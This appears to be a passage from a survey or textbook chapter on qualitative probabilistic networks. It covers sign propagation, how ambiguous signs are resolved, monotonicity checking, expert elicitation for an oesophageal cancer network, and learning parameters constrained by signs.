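Diagnosis runs from effects to causes, so a program must also know the sign of an arrow in reverse. For variables that are either true or false, the sign stays the same. Renooij (1996), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks (the Binary Case)*, proves this by rearranging P(B | A) ≥ P(B | not A) into

P(A and B) × P(neither) ≥ P(A only) × P(B only).

Swapping A and B leaves this inequality unchanged, so smoke raises the probability of fire exactly when fire raises the probability of smoke.

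*A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (Carter, 2022) shows that the same does not hold for variables with more than two values, although researchers had assumed for years that it did. In one of its examples, X and Y each take the values 1, 2 and 3, and raising X always makes high values of Y more likely. Yet when Y rises from 2 to 3, the probability that X has its lowest value goes up from 0.17 to 0.27.

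The mistake affects a published example about a space shuttle engine, where a probe measures the temperature near two tanks. In the original analysis, a high reading meant that the temperature was probably higher, a leak was more likely and the pressure in the tank was probably lower. Carter supposes that the true temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and that the probe is usually exact but occasionally fails and shows a random figure between 5 and 10. A higher temperature still makes higher readings more likely, as the "+" requires. But a reading of 4 means that the temperature is 4, while a reading of 6 leaves a small chance that it is 1. The reversed "+" is therefore wrong and becomes "?", as do the conclusions about the leak and the pressure, which depend on it.

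Carter suggests making such variables true or false, for example by recording only whether a reading is above some critical level. This loses detail but makes the signs valid again. Another option is to redefine "+" with a stricter condition that holds in both directions, though many relationships that people would call positive fail it. Every variable in the fire network is true or false, so the problem doesn't arise there.

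### The propagation algorithm

Wellman's original method simplified the diagram by removing variables and reversing arrows until only the variables of interest remained. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, introduced an algorithm that leaves the diagram intact and finds the effect of an observation on every variable at once. The algorithm extended their earlier scheme, which worked only if at most one path connected any two variables.

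A program starts with the network's signs and one new observation, and proceeds as follows:

1. Give every variable the sign 0, for "no change".
2. Give the observed variable "+" if it is true and "−" if it is false.
3. For each neighbour that the observation can affect, chain the variable's sign with the sign of the link between them, and pass the result to the neighbour.
4. Combine the incoming sign with the sign that the neighbour already has.
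5. If the neighbour's sign has changed, repeat steps 3 and 4 from that neighbour.
6. Stop when no sign changes.

The program doesn't pass signs through observed variables, because their values are fixed. It also doesn't pass a sign from one cause to another through a shared effect, unless the effect or something that follows from it has been observed. In that case, the two causes have a direct link whose sign is that of their product synergy.

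The algorithm ends quickly because a variable's sign can change at most twice. It can go from 0 to "+" or "−", and from there to "?", but under the combining table it never goes back. Each link carries at most two signs in each direction, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of links. The fire network has three arrows and one link between the causes, so it needs at most sixteen steps. Calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard in general, so a program can work out signs in networks where exact probabilities would take far too long.

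### Alarm, then smoke

Suppose the caretaker hears the new alarm. The program gives the alarm "+" and passes "+" to fire and tampering, because both arrows are positive. It then passes "+" from fire to smoke, which the caretaker hasn't looked for yet.

Next she sees smoke. The program resets the signs to 0, so that they now show changes from her beliefs after the alarm. Smoke passes "+" to fire. The alarm has already sounded, so fire and tampering now have a direct link with a negative sign, and tampering receives "−". The next table shows the signs beside the exact probabilities for the new alarm:

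| Evidence | Sign for fire | P(fire) | Sign for tampering | P(tampering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.01 | | 0.02 |
| Alarm | + | 0.37 | + | 0.63 |
| Then smoke | + | 0.98 | − | 0.04 |
| Both, combined | + | | ? | |

Every sign in the middle two rows is correct. The network shows that both clues support fire and that smoke explains away tampering. But when the program combines the two clues' effects on tampering, "+" and "−", it gets "?".

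If she sees the smoke first, the program gets a better answer. Smoke alone doesn't change the probability of tampering, so tampering has the sign 0. When the alarm then sounds, tampering receives "+", and the combined sign is "+". This is correct because the probability of tampering has risen from 0.02 to 0.04.

This holds whatever the exact numbers are. Seeing the smoke leaves the caretaker's belief in tampering unchanged. Tampering makes this alarm more likely to sound whether or not there is a fire, so hearing it must raise that belief.

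Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons, in *Propagation of Multiple Observations in QPNs Revisited*, prove a general result of this kind. If someone observes an effect and one of its two causes, the effect's direct influence on the other cause always outweighs the explaining away. They use this result to adapt the algorithm for observations that arrive together, so that it ignores the links those observations create between causes.

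The adapted program also doesn't pass a sign to a variable if the other observations make that sign irrelevant to it. Renooij and colleagues illustrate this with cancer of the oesophagus, where long tumours are more often circular and more often grow through the wall. Suppose a tumour is long but not circular. If the original program enters "not circular" first, it passes "−" through the length to the growth, and the later "+" for length turns this into "?". But in this network, the shape adds nothing about growth once the length is known, so the adapted program leaves the shape out and correctly gives "+". Its answers no longer depend on the order of the evidence, and they are the strongest that the signs allow.

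Even the best sign for tampering isn't enough for the caretaker to decide whether to look for a vandal. It shows that tampering is more probable than it was at the start, and the earlier "−" shows that it is less probable than after the alarm alone. If she knows those two probabilities, 0.02 and 0.63, she can conclude that the current one is between them, but the signs don't show that it is close to 0.02. If she saw the fire itself, the probability of tampering would be 0.0201, a rise too small to matter.

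### A trade-off that no ordering removes

If the alarm sounds but there is no smoke, the alarm makes fire more likely and the absence of smoke makes it less likely, so fire gets a "?" regardless of which observation is entered first. Tampering gets a "+" because both observations make it more likely.

The "?" is the only correct answer here. With the probabilities in the table, the probability of fire ends at 0.06, above its prior of 0.01. In a second building, where smoke accompanied 99 per cent of fires instead of 90 per cent, the absence of smoke would be stronger evidence against a fire, and the probability would end at 0.006, below the prior. Both buildings have the same network of signs, so no method that uses only those signs can tell them apart. Resolving such cases requires additional information about strength or context.

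### Ruling out bad plans

A definite sign holds for every set of probabilities that fits the network, so signs are more useful for rejecting bad options than for choosing the best one. In Wellman's example, a patient might have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects. A test gives a positive result more often when the disease is present, but it carries some risk.

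A plan specifies whether to test and whether to treat after each possible result, which gives eight combinations. Some make no sense, such as not testing but treating only if the test is positive. Testing and then treating everyone, or nobody, is worse than doing the same without the test, because the test puts patients at risk without changing their treatment.

The hardest plan to eliminate is the seemingly absurd one of testing patients and treating only those who test negative, because no single alternative is better in every case. For example, this plan can beat treating only those who test positive if the test misses most cases and the treatment is nearly harmless.

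Wellman compares treating only the patients who test negative with skipping the test and tossing a biased coin, then treating the patient if it comes up heads. The coin comes up heads as often as a sick patient would test negative, so both plans treat sick patients equally often. A healthy patient is at least as likely to test negative as a sick one, so the coin plan treats healthy patients no more often. It also avoids the risk of the test. The coin plan is therefore at least as good, but it can't be better than both treating everyone and treating nobody. So one of those two plans is always at least as good as treating the patients who test negative, although the signs don't determine which.

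Three plans remain: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat if positive. Choosing among them requires some idea of how common the disease is, how accurate the test is and how bad the side effects are. Wellman argues that it misses the point to reject "test but do not treat" because a program calculated a lower expected value for it, since the plan would be rejected whatever numbers the model used.

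### Checking the signs

All this depends on the signs being right, and it is easy to get one wrong. An engineer might well put "+" on both arrows into the original fire alarm, since fires and tampering usually set alarms off. Suppose the alarm sounds and the caretaker then sees the fire. With the engineer's signs, Renooij and colleagues' algorithm would show tampering as more probable than it was before any evidence, when its probability has actually fallen from 0.02 to 0.01.

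The engineer could have avoided the mistake by asking about each arrow separately for each state of the other parents, including "If someone has tampered with the alarm, does a fire make it more likely to sound?" With one other parent, that takes two questions per arrow. With nine others, it takes 512, half the number of probabilities in a full table. In practice people make one judgement to cover all the states, so errors are most likely to go unnoticed in the rare combinations.

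If the network already has numerical tables, a program can read the sign of every arrow from them. Checking the behaviour of the whole network is much harder, for example checking that worse test results never make a severe disease less probable, as a doctor would expect. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2004) calls a network isotone in distribution if raising the observed values never makes higher values of the output less likely, and isotone in mode if raising them never lowers the most probable value of the output.

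With three or more output values, neither property guarantees the other. Suppose the probabilities of mild, moderate and severe disease are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, and worse test results change them to 0, 0.55 and 0.45. Severe disease is now more probable, as the first property requires, but the most probable value has changed from severe to moderate.

Van der Gaag and colleagues prove that checking either property is coNP^PP-complete, which probably makes it far harder than NP-complete problems. One pair of observations that breaks the rule shows that a network isn't monotone, but there may be an enormous number of pairs to search, and testing each pair requires calculating probabilities in the network, which is itself hard. In networks with at most one path between any two variables, this calculation is fast, but the pairs must still be searched, and the problem remains coNP-complete.

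They therefore use signs as a quick partial test. A program reads the sign of each arrow from the tables and propagates the signs from each observable variable to the output. If every result is "+", the network is isotone in distribution. If some result is "?", the test is inconclusive. In the fire network with its original alarm, the probability of fire is 0.00002 with neither smoke nor an alarm, 0.02 with smoke alone, 0.06 with the alarm alone and 0.98 with both. Adding a clue never lowers the probability, but the sign test can't confirm this because the arrow from fire to the alarm is "?".

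The researchers applied the test to a network that determines the stage of a patient's oesophageal cancer, which they had built with specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The network had given the correct stage for about 85 per cent of 156 patients, but it consistently failed for one group. It has 23 variables for test results, and medical knowledge implies that 21 of them have a monotone relationship with the stage. The signs confirmed 19 of these relationships and left two as "?". On examining those two, the researchers found that the network violated the expected relationships, which explained its errors for that group.

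## Settling ambiguous signs

Once a "?" appears in a network of signs, it tends to spread to every variable further along. Most ambiguous signs arise because influences with opposite signs meet at the same variable, or because a single influence changes direction with the state of another variable, as fire's influence on the original alarm does. The two causes have different remedies, all of which need more information than one sign per arrow.

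### Strong and weak influences

*Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Resolving Trade-offs* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2006) uses a medical example with invented figures. Antibiotics can cure typhoid fever and so prevent the diarrhoea it causes. They can also upset the bacteria in the gut, which makes diarrhoea more likely. The first path has the sign "−" and the second "+", so a network of signs gives "?" for the overall effect.

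Their remedy is to split the influences into strong and weak ones at a cut-off, α. A strong influence changes the probability of its effect by at least α, whatever the other parents do. A weak influence never changes it by more than α. With α = 0.3, the example looks like this:

| Arrow | Change in the probability of the effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics to typhoid | −0.34 | −− |
| Typhoid to diarrhoea | +0.79 or +0.80 | ++ |
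| Antibiotics to altered gut bacteria | +0.05 | + |
| Altered gut bacteria to diarrhoea | +0.14 or +0.15 | + |

An expert can sort the arrows into strong and weak without choosing a value for α, as long as every arrow she calls strong has a larger effect than every arrow she calls weak.

Strength decreases along a chain because the changes multiply and none can exceed 1. Two strong links in a row guarantee a change of only α², or 0.09, which may be less than the effect of a single weak link. Two weak links can produce a change of at most α². A strong link followed by a weak one can produce at most α, because the strong link's effect might be close to 1. The program therefore attaches an exponent to each sign to record which power of α limits it.

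In the example, the typhoid path lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.09, and the bacteria path raises it by at most 0.09. The combined sign is therefore "−", and with the full figures the probability falls from 0.35 to 0.09. In general, when a strong influence conflicts with a weak one, the strong one determines the sign if its exponent is no larger than the weak one's. If the antibiotics had also acted on diarrhoea through a single weak arrow, that arrow could have raised the probability by as much as 0.3, and the combined sign would have stayed "?".

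The order in which signs are added matters here, unlike with ordinary signs. Suppose a strong "+", a weak "+" and a weak "−" with equal exponents meet at one variable. Adding the two positive signs first gives a strong "+", which outweighs the "−". Adding the two weak signs first gives "?", which stays "?" whatever is added to it. Both answers are correct, but "?" is uninformative, so a program should add up the positive signs and the negative signs separately before comparing them.

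The program can also keep a list of exponents instead of a single one. In one example, where ten conflicting signs reach a variable, the simple method gives "?" and the list method gives a strong "+". The list method is slower because the program may have to follow every path through the network, and in a dense network the number of paths grows exponentially. To limit this, the program can fall back on ordinary signs after a fixed number of additions.

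A harder problem is that strength, unlike direction, can change when a program reasons against an arrow. A fire raises the probability of smoke by 0.89. In the other direction, the probability of fire is 0.48 with smoke and 0.001 without, a gap of about 0.48. If the prior for fire were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the gap would be only 0.08. With a cutoff α of 0.3, the reversed arrow is therefore strong in a building with the higher prior and weak in one with the lower. Renooij and van der Gaag (1999), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, treat the reversed strength as unknown. In their longer report, they prefer to ask the expert for it, because an unknown strength settles few conflicts. But her answer has to account for the prior, which she may have been unwilling to give.

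Some networks also have no usable cut-off. In the example where tampering hardly ever disables the alarm, a fire raises the probability of an alarm by 0.99 if nobody has tampered with it and by 0.145 if somebody has. Tampering raises the probability by 0.85 if there is no fire and by 0.005 if there is one. For any cut-off α between 0.005 and 0.99, at least one of these two arrows is neither strong nor weak.

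The combination rules are proved for one observation that acts along several paths. They can give the wrong sign for two observations that pull in opposite directions, such as an alarm without smoke. The probability of fire differs by 0.48 between smoke and no smoke, but by only 0.37 between an alarm and no alarm. An alarm without smoke raises the probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.06, although with α = 0.4 the rules would treat smoke as the strong influence and make fire less likely. Nearly all of the 0.48 comes from the presence of smoke, and its absence alone lowers the probability only from 0.01 to 0.001.

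### Certain effects and orders of magnitude

In *Refining reasoning in qualitative probabilistic networks*, Parsons uses himself as an example. He has fallen ill, which makes a hospital stay more likely, but he also exercises, which keeps him fit and makes a stay less likely.

His simplest remedy is the categorical influence, which makes an effect certain (or impossible) whatever the other causes do. If illness always led to hospital, the person's fitness would no longer matter. Two categorical influences can never conflict, because the effect would need a probability of both 1 and 0. But such an influence works in only one direction, and only when the cause is certain. It is also rare. Even in the fire network, the probability that a fire sets off an alarm nobody has tampered with is only 0.99.

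In Parsons's second remedy, an expert compares influences in pairs, judging one to be negligible beside the other, distant from it, comparable to it or close to it. If the influence of fitness on hospital is negligible beside that of illness, and the probabilities of fitness and illness have risen by about the same amount, then hospital has become more likely. The program needs both kinds of comparison, and there can be many of them. A network with 46 arrows has 1,035 pairs of influences. Renooij and van der Gaag also consider the four relations ill-defined.

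Comparing sizes of change doesn't show which of two hypotheses ends up more probable, because that also depends on their priors. Parsons's third remedy therefore gives every influence, change and prior a label on a fixed scale. Influences are strong or weak, and changes are big, medium or little. In the example, illness changes the probability of hospital by a medium to big amount, and fitness changes it by a little to medium amount. His rule ranks one range above another if both its ends are at least as high as the other's, so he concludes that hospital has become more likely.

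The two ranges overlap, however, so the labels alone don't prove the conclusion. It does hold if the boundaries divide the scales evenly, with influences split at 0.5 and changes at a third and two-thirds. Illness then raises the probability of hospital by at least two-thirds of 0.5, or 0.33, and fitness lowers it by at most that much.

### Influences that change direction

Knowing an influence's strength doesn't help with the original fire alarm, because fire's influence on it has no fixed direction. Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons, in *Context-specific Sign-propagation in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, propose storing a separate sign for each context, meaning each state of the other parents. The program uses the sign that fits what the user has observed. The arrow from fire to alarm gets "+" without tampering, "−" with tampering, and "?" when nobody has checked for tampering.

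The expert doesn't need to give a sign for every context. If she gives one for "no tampering", it also holds for "no tampering and a new battery" unless she specifies otherwise. If two contexts that can occur together have opposite signs, the influence must be 0 when both occur, because it can be neither negative nor positive.

Context-specific signs can also settle conflicts between paths. In another invented example, surgery for cancer of the oesophagus may remove the tumour, which lengthens life, or cause a lung complication, which shortens it. With ordinary signs, the overall effect of surgery on survival is "?". But only smokers get the complication, so for a non-smoker the second path has sign 0 and the overall effect is "+". Surgery raises a non-smoker's chance of surviving a year from 0.50 to 0.70. For a smoker it lowers the chance to 0.24, but the overall sign is still "?" because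 both paths remain open.

The researchers counted how much of this information ordinary signs omit in two real medical networks. In ALARM, a patient-monitoring network, 20 of the 46 arrows get a "?". Those 20 arrows cover 108 contexts, and the sign is definite in 70 of them. In a network for cancer of the oesophagus, 15 of the 59 arrows get a "?", and the sign is definite in only 11 of their 49 contexts. In the remaining contexts, the sign is ambiguous even though the states of all the other parents are known. This can happen only with variables that have three or more values, where raising a cause may make a middle value of the effect more likely and both extremes less likely. The figures count arrows in contexts, so they don't show how many users' questions would get a definite answer.

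A caretaker who has just heard the alarm usually hasn't checked for tampering, so the context-specific sign is still "?". She does know that tampering is rare. Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag (2003), in *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs*, let the expert state the direction of an influence as things currently stand, and call this a situational sign. For the original alarm, the current probabilities are:

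P(alarm | fire) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.98

P(alarm | no fire) = 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.017

The situational sign is therefore "+", and it expires once the probability of tampering passes the turning point of about 0.74.

A program without numbers can't detect when the probability of tampering passes 0.74, so it uses the sign of the additive synergy. This sign is negative for the alarm because tampering weakens the influence of fire. Evidence that makes tampering less likely therefore can't overturn the "+". Evidence that makes it more likely might, so the program replaces the "+" with "?" as soon as it receives any. It would do this if fresh scratches on the casing raised the probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.10, although the true sign would still be "+". If the caretaker learns for certain whether anyone has tampered with the alarm, the influence has a fixed sign again,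 "−" if somebody has and "+" if nobody has.

The published procedure is more cautious than it needs to be when the alarm sounds, which is the case that matters most to her. It rechecks fire's sign whenever the probability of tampering changes, even halfway through a calculation. Hearing the alarm makes tampering more likely, so the procedure would withdraw the "+" and return "?" for fire. But how the alarm changes the probability of fire depends on how likely tampering was before the alarm sounded. Keeping the starting sign gives "+", which is correct because the probability of fire rises from 0.01 to 0.37.

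Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij (2004) tested the idea in *Introducing Situational Signs in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, using the records of 156 patients with cancer of the oesophagus. They simplified a numerical network to true-or-false variables and read the signs from it. Only one influence changed direction. Spread to distant lymph nodes makes cancer in the neck more likely if the tumour is low in the oesophagus, but less likely if the tumour is high, because the neck nodes then count as local. Most tumours are low, so the starting sign was "+".

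The records of 85 patients contained no neck examination, so the sign had no effect for them. For the other 71 (45 per cent of all patients), the ordinary network sent a "?" from the neck findings to the variable for lymph node spread. With the situational sign, this happened for only 19 patients, or 12 per cent.

All 52 patients who gained a definite answer had a clear neck and a low tumour, and for each the answer was that distant spread had become less likely. All 11 patients with evidence of cancer in the neck still got a "?". A positive neck finding makes a low tumour less likely, so the program withdrew the sign, as it would for the caretaker's alarm. In seven of the 11, an examination of the oesophagus had shown a low tumour. If the program had checked the sign against that examination alone, it would have kept the sign at "+" and warned of distant spread in all seven.

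### Finding where the ambiguity starts

When a "?" remains, it helps to trace it to its source. Suppose the antibiotics network also includes dehydration, which diarrhoea can cause. With ordinary signs, both diarrhoea and dehydration get a "?", but the conflict arises only at diarrhoea, where the two paths meet. An expert who can judge which path has the stronger effect settles both signs with one answer. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (Renooij, van der Gaag, Parsons and Green, 2000) presents an algorithm that finds such points and identifies the information that would settle the conflict.

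Renooij and van der Gaag suggest having the expert supply strong and weak signs only for paths that conflict. The program then passes an ordinary sign on to the rest of the network. The expert has to compare only a few influences at a time, and each conflict can have its own cut-off between strong and weak. This would remove one of the main burdens of their scheme, which otherwise requires a single cut-off for the whole network.

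### Using numbers only where signs fail

Liu and Wellman (1998), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, assume that a full set of numerical tables already exists and use signs to avoid part of the calculation. To find how one variable affects another, their program takes these steps:

1. Delete the variables that have no bearing on the question.
2. Propagate signs, and stop if the answer is definite.
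3. Otherwise remove one variable near the source of the "?" by summing over its values, which gives new tables for the variables that remain.
4. Read the new signs from those tables and return to step 2.

An exact calculation of how antibiotics affect dehydration has to remove typhoid, gut bacteria and diarrhoea from the network. If the program removes typhoid and gut bacteria first, a single arrow leads from antibiotics to diarrhoea. Its table shows that antibiotics lower the probability of diarrhoea from 0.35 to 0.09, so its sign is "−". The arrow from diarrhoea to dehydration is "+", so the overall effect is "−", and the program never has to remove diarrhoea.

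Liu and Wellman tested the method on random networks of ten variables in which every arrow had a definite sign. They generated 10,000 networks for each of four settings and asked how the first variable affected the last in each network. The table shows what share of the full calculation the program had done when it reached an answer. Reversing an arrow is the basic step in removing a variable.

| Average size after step 1 | Most values per variable | Variables removed | Arrows reversed |
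|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 variables, 14.2 arrows | 2 | 70% | 72% |
| 8.0 variables, 14.4 arrows | 3 | 73% | 75% |
| 9.2 variables, 26.1 arrows | 2 | 85% | 87% |
| 9.4 variables, 26.8 arrows | 3 | 86% | 87% |

The method saved 13 to 30 per cent of the work, with larger savings in sparse networks. It settled every question, but only because the researchers discarded any that remained ambiguous after an exact calculation. They concede that the savings in arrow reversals are probably optimistic, since they measured them against an arbitrary order for the rest of the calculation. The experiment didn't separate questions that signs alone could answer from those that needed some numbers, so the saving on real conflicts may be smaller. Two rules for choosing the next variable gave almost identical results.

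Their second method merges a variable's values into coarser groups, calculates upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, and refines the groups until the bounds determine the sign. They did not test it.

With either method, the expert must still supply all the numbers, so the remaining benefit is a modest gain in speed. Liu and Wellman acknowledge that anyone who has a complete numerical model "may as well use the precise model for everything", and suspect this is the main reason qualitative methods have had little practical use.

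### Ranges, signs and numbers in one network

An expert may know some probabilities well, be able to give ranges for others, and know only the direction of influence for the rest. A semi-qualitative network accepts all three. It answers a question with the lowest and highest probabilities that any probability tables consistent with the expert's statements would give.

This can settle the case of an alarm without smoke, which signs alone can't. Suppose the engineer says only that the alarm sounds in at least 90 per cent of fires and on at most 5 per cent of occasions without a fire, and that smoke accompanies at most 90 per cent of fires. The alarm is then at least 18 times as probable with a fire as without one, and the absence of smoke is at least 0.1 times as probable with a fire as without one. Together they are at least 1.8 times as probable with a fire, so the probability of fire must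 have risen, whatever its prior was.

The program has to compare the probabilities before and after the evidence under the same set of tables. If the prior for fire is between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other figures are those of the original network, the posterior after an alarm without smoke is between 0.006 and 0.39. The posterior is higher than the prior for every prior in that range, so the overlap between the two ranges does not justify a "?".

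Searching over all the permitted tables takes a lot of computation. Cassio de Campos and Fabio Cozman proved in *Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2005) that exact inference in semi-qualitative networks is NP^PP-complete. The monotonicity check described earlier is in the complementary class, coNP^PP. Exact inference in semi-qualitative networks is probably much harder than ordinary inference in a Bayesian network because, roughly speaking, a program has to search for the most extreme tables and do a full probability calculation to check each candidate. De Campos and Cozman turn the problem into maximising an expression made of products of unknown probabilities, which standard optimisation methods can handle in small networks.

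### Do the remedies bring the numbers back?

A sceptic could say that each remedy brings back the numbers that a network of signs was meant to avoid. The remedies differ a good deal in how far this is true:

| Remedy | Extra input | Numbers needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak signs | A strength for each arrow, in both directions | None, if the expert can sort the arrows | The cut-off must suit every state of the other parents |
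| Categorical influences | Which causes make an effect certain | None | They are rare |
| Relative magnitudes | Comparisons between pairs of influences and pairs of changes | None | Too many pairs |
| Absolute magnitudes | A size label for each influence, change and prior | Boundaries between the labels | The labels' ranges overlap |
| Context-specific signs | A sign for each context that matters | None | Somebody has to observe the context |
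| Situational signs | The current direction, and the sign of the additive synergy | None | They expire as evidence comes in |
| Incremental use of numbers | A full set of tables | All | It saves only computing time |
| Semi-qualitative networks | Any mixture of signs, ranges and figures | Some | Exact answers are very hard to compute |

The objection is weakest against context-specific signs, which add only more directions of influence. A situational sign does imply a numerical bound, in this case that the probability of tampering is below 0.74. But the engineer doesn't need to know that bound or estimate the probability. She only has to judge whether, as things stand, a fire makes the alarm more likely to sound.

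The objection is correct for a method that would settle every conflict, and Liu and Wellman's proof that the task is NP-hard shows why. Suppose we add a switch and an effect to a network containing a variable Y, which is true with unknown probability p. When the switch is on, the effect happens exactly when Y is false. When it is off, the effect happens only if Y is true, and then with probability ε. Turning the switch on makes the effect more likely exactly when 1 − p is greater than ε × p, which means p is below 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.25, the sign of the switch's influence shows whether p is below 0.8. Repeating this with other values of ε, and with a similar construction for values of p below a half, narrows p down to any precision. A method that could find all such signs could therefore be used to measure any probability in the network.

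The partial remedies don't settle the case of the alarm without smoke. This evidence makes fire more likely if smoke accompanies fewer than about 98.3 per cent of fires, and less likely if it accompanies more. The two buildings with the same signs had 90 and 99 per cent. In both, the arrow from fire to smoke is "+", it is strong on any sensible cut-off, and no other variable changes its direction. The engineer could instead judge directly whether an alarm without smoke is more likely when there is a fire (0.098 in the first building) or when there isn't (0.017). This comparison needs no numbers, but by Bayes' theorem it is equivalent to asking whether the evidence makes fire more likely, so an engineer who can make it doesn't need the network to answer that question.

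## Using qualitative judgements to build and explain numerical networks

With full tables, the engineer can work out whether an alarm without smoke makes a fire more likely, which she couldn't do from signs alone. If she builds the tables, her existing qualitative judgements can help her fill them in and explain the results.

### Eliciting hundreds of probabilities

The numerical network for staging oesophageal cancer, whose signs later exposed two faults, required 900 probabilities for 39 variables. In *Probabilities for a probabilistic network*, Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2002) explain why they had to rely on the judgement of two oncologists. The cancer is rare in the Netherlands, so patient records were sparse, and published figures often gave the reverse of the conditional probability they needed. For example, papers reported that 70 per cent of patients with the cancer smoke,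 but the network required the probability that a smoker develops it.

For more than a year the team tried standard methods without success. The oncologists marked probabilities on a line labelled 0, 50 and 100, but the line gave them little guidance, and they tended to space their marks so that they looked good. The notation for conditional probabilities confused them. They couldn't picture 100 patients who shared a rare combination of features. They found it unnatural and sometimes unethical to choose between imaginary bets on a patient's condition, and this method took far too long for each probability.

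The team then put each question in plain words beside its own vertical line. One question was how likely a patient's polypoid (mushroom-shaped) tumour shorter than 5 cm is to have grown into the muscle layer of the oesophagus, but no further. Each line had the figures 0, 15, 25, 50, 75, 85 and 100 on one side and seven expressions on the other: "(almost) impossible", "improbable", "uncertain", "fifty-fifty", "expected", "probable" and "(almost) certain". The experts could mark any point on the line.

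People read probability words differently, so the team placed the words near the figures instead of exactly level with them. Oncologists avoid the word "impossible" and use "improbable" for things that almost never happen, so the two oncologists took "improbable" to mean 5 per cent or less and marked the line below the word. If they had chosen from a fixed list of grades, the program would have recorded the wrong value.

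With this method the oncologists gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, and five interviews of about two hours each were enough. Each interview also took the interviewers about ten hours to prepare and two to five hours to process, for a total of 60 to 75 hours across all five.

The experts also began to give one set of probabilities as an adjustment of another. After giving the figures for short polypoid tumours, they said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same length were 10 per cent worse off. The team and the experts agreed this meant that a tenth of the patients at each of the first three depths of invasion would have been one level deeper. If the probabilities of the four depths are 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10 for polypoid tumours, they become 0.09, 0.28, 0.48 and 0.15 for ulcerating ones. Such a "trend" moves probability in only one direction, so it is a qualitative influence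 with an amount attached. Trends supplied 241 of the 900 probabilities.

The team used the records of 156 patients for a rough check of the experts' probabilities. They could estimate 368 of the probabilities from the records, and 68 per cent of the experts' figures for these fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the estimate. The test was lenient, because the intervals were 0.25 wide on average. Of the 23 trends the team could check, nine matched the records in direction and size, although some comparisons rested on very few patients. The experts may also have favoured the values printed on the scale. Leaving out 0 and 100 per cent, a fifth of the probabilities they gave directly were exactly 15, 25, 50, 75 or 85 per cent.

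Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, report that an early version of the network found the recorded stage for 94 of 155 patients. In the later study it did so for only 80 of 156. It reached the 85 per cent success rate mentioned earlier only after the team corrected mistakes in the records and added three variables for diagnostic tests. The probabilities were still rough first assessments at that point, so errors in them were not the network's main problem at first.

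The builders planned to vary each probability in turn, see how much the network's answers changed, and refine only the probabilities that mattered. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) reports that 206 of the 932 probabilities in a slightly larger version were influential before anyone entered patient data. That data can change which probabilities matter, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each patient.

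Later trials suggest that the combined scale makes the task more comfortable without making the answers more accurate. Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, gave 107 students eight questions with known answers, such as the chance that at least two people in a group of 20 share a birthday. The correct answer is 41 per cent, but the average answers of the four groups ranged from 16 to 26 per cent. Students with the combined scale did no better than students with figures alone, but they felt more certain. Among arts students, average certainty was 3.5 out of 5 with the combined scale and 2.9 with figures alone. This added confidence is a doubtful benefit unless it keeps a reluctant expert answering.

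*Medicine in words and numbers* (Witteman, Renooij and Koele, 2007) compared probability scales that used words, figures or both, with 86 Dutch general practitioners as participants. Across twelve short medical cases, the type of scale made no significant difference to the probabilities the doctors gave. Half of the 22 least experienced doctors preferred words. Of the 34 with at least 19 years in practice, 19 preferred figures and only four preferred words. Offering both is therefore a sensible default for a network builder who doesn't know which her experts will prefer.

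### Signs as constraints on sparse data

When some records exist, a program can estimate the probability tables from them and use an expert's signs to correct the estimates. *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences* (Feelders and van der Gaag, 2012) treats each sign as an inequality between entries of the same table.

Suppose a cause has a positive influence on an effect. In the records, the effect appears in 10 of the 20 cases without the cause and in 2 of the 5 cases with it. The raw estimates of the effect's probability are therefore 0.5 without the cause and 0.4 with it, which contradicts the assumed positive influence.

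The constrained estimate is the pair of probabilities that makes the records most probable among all pairs that respect the sign. Let p be the probability of the effect without the cause and q the probability with it. The program maximises

p¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰ × q² × (1 − q)³, subject to q ≥ p.

Without the condition, the expression is largest at p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, which violates the sign. It falls steadily away from this single peak, so the best permitted pair lies on the border of the permitted region, where p = q. There the expression becomes p¹² × (1 − p)¹³, which is largest at p = 12/25 = 0.48. Both entries therefore become 0.48, the average of the raw estimates weighted by the number of cases. The records are only 1.08 times as probable under the raw estimates as under this shared value, so they hardly conflict with the sign.

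Signs for particular contexts work in the same way. For example, fire's influence on the original alarm has opposite signs with and without tampering. When an influence is zero, the program pools two rows into one.

With several causes, the program has to find which rows to average. It looks at groups of rows that include, for each row, every row the signs place below it. It finds the group with the lowest average, assigns that average to all its rows, removes them and repeats. There are 7,580 such groups for five causes with signs and 2.4 trillion for seven, so the method is practical for up to five or six causes with signs. Causes without a sign add less difficulty because they split the table into separate smaller problems.

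Feelders and van der Gaag measured the benefit by generating random records from two medical networks and estimating the networks' probability tables with and without signs. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true distributions, a measure of error that is 0 when they are identical.

| Network | Cases | No signs | Signs | Signs and zeros for contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
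| Brain tumour | 20 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| Brain tumour | 50 | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| Brain tumour | 500 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Oesophageal cancer | 50 | 0.525 | 0.504 | |
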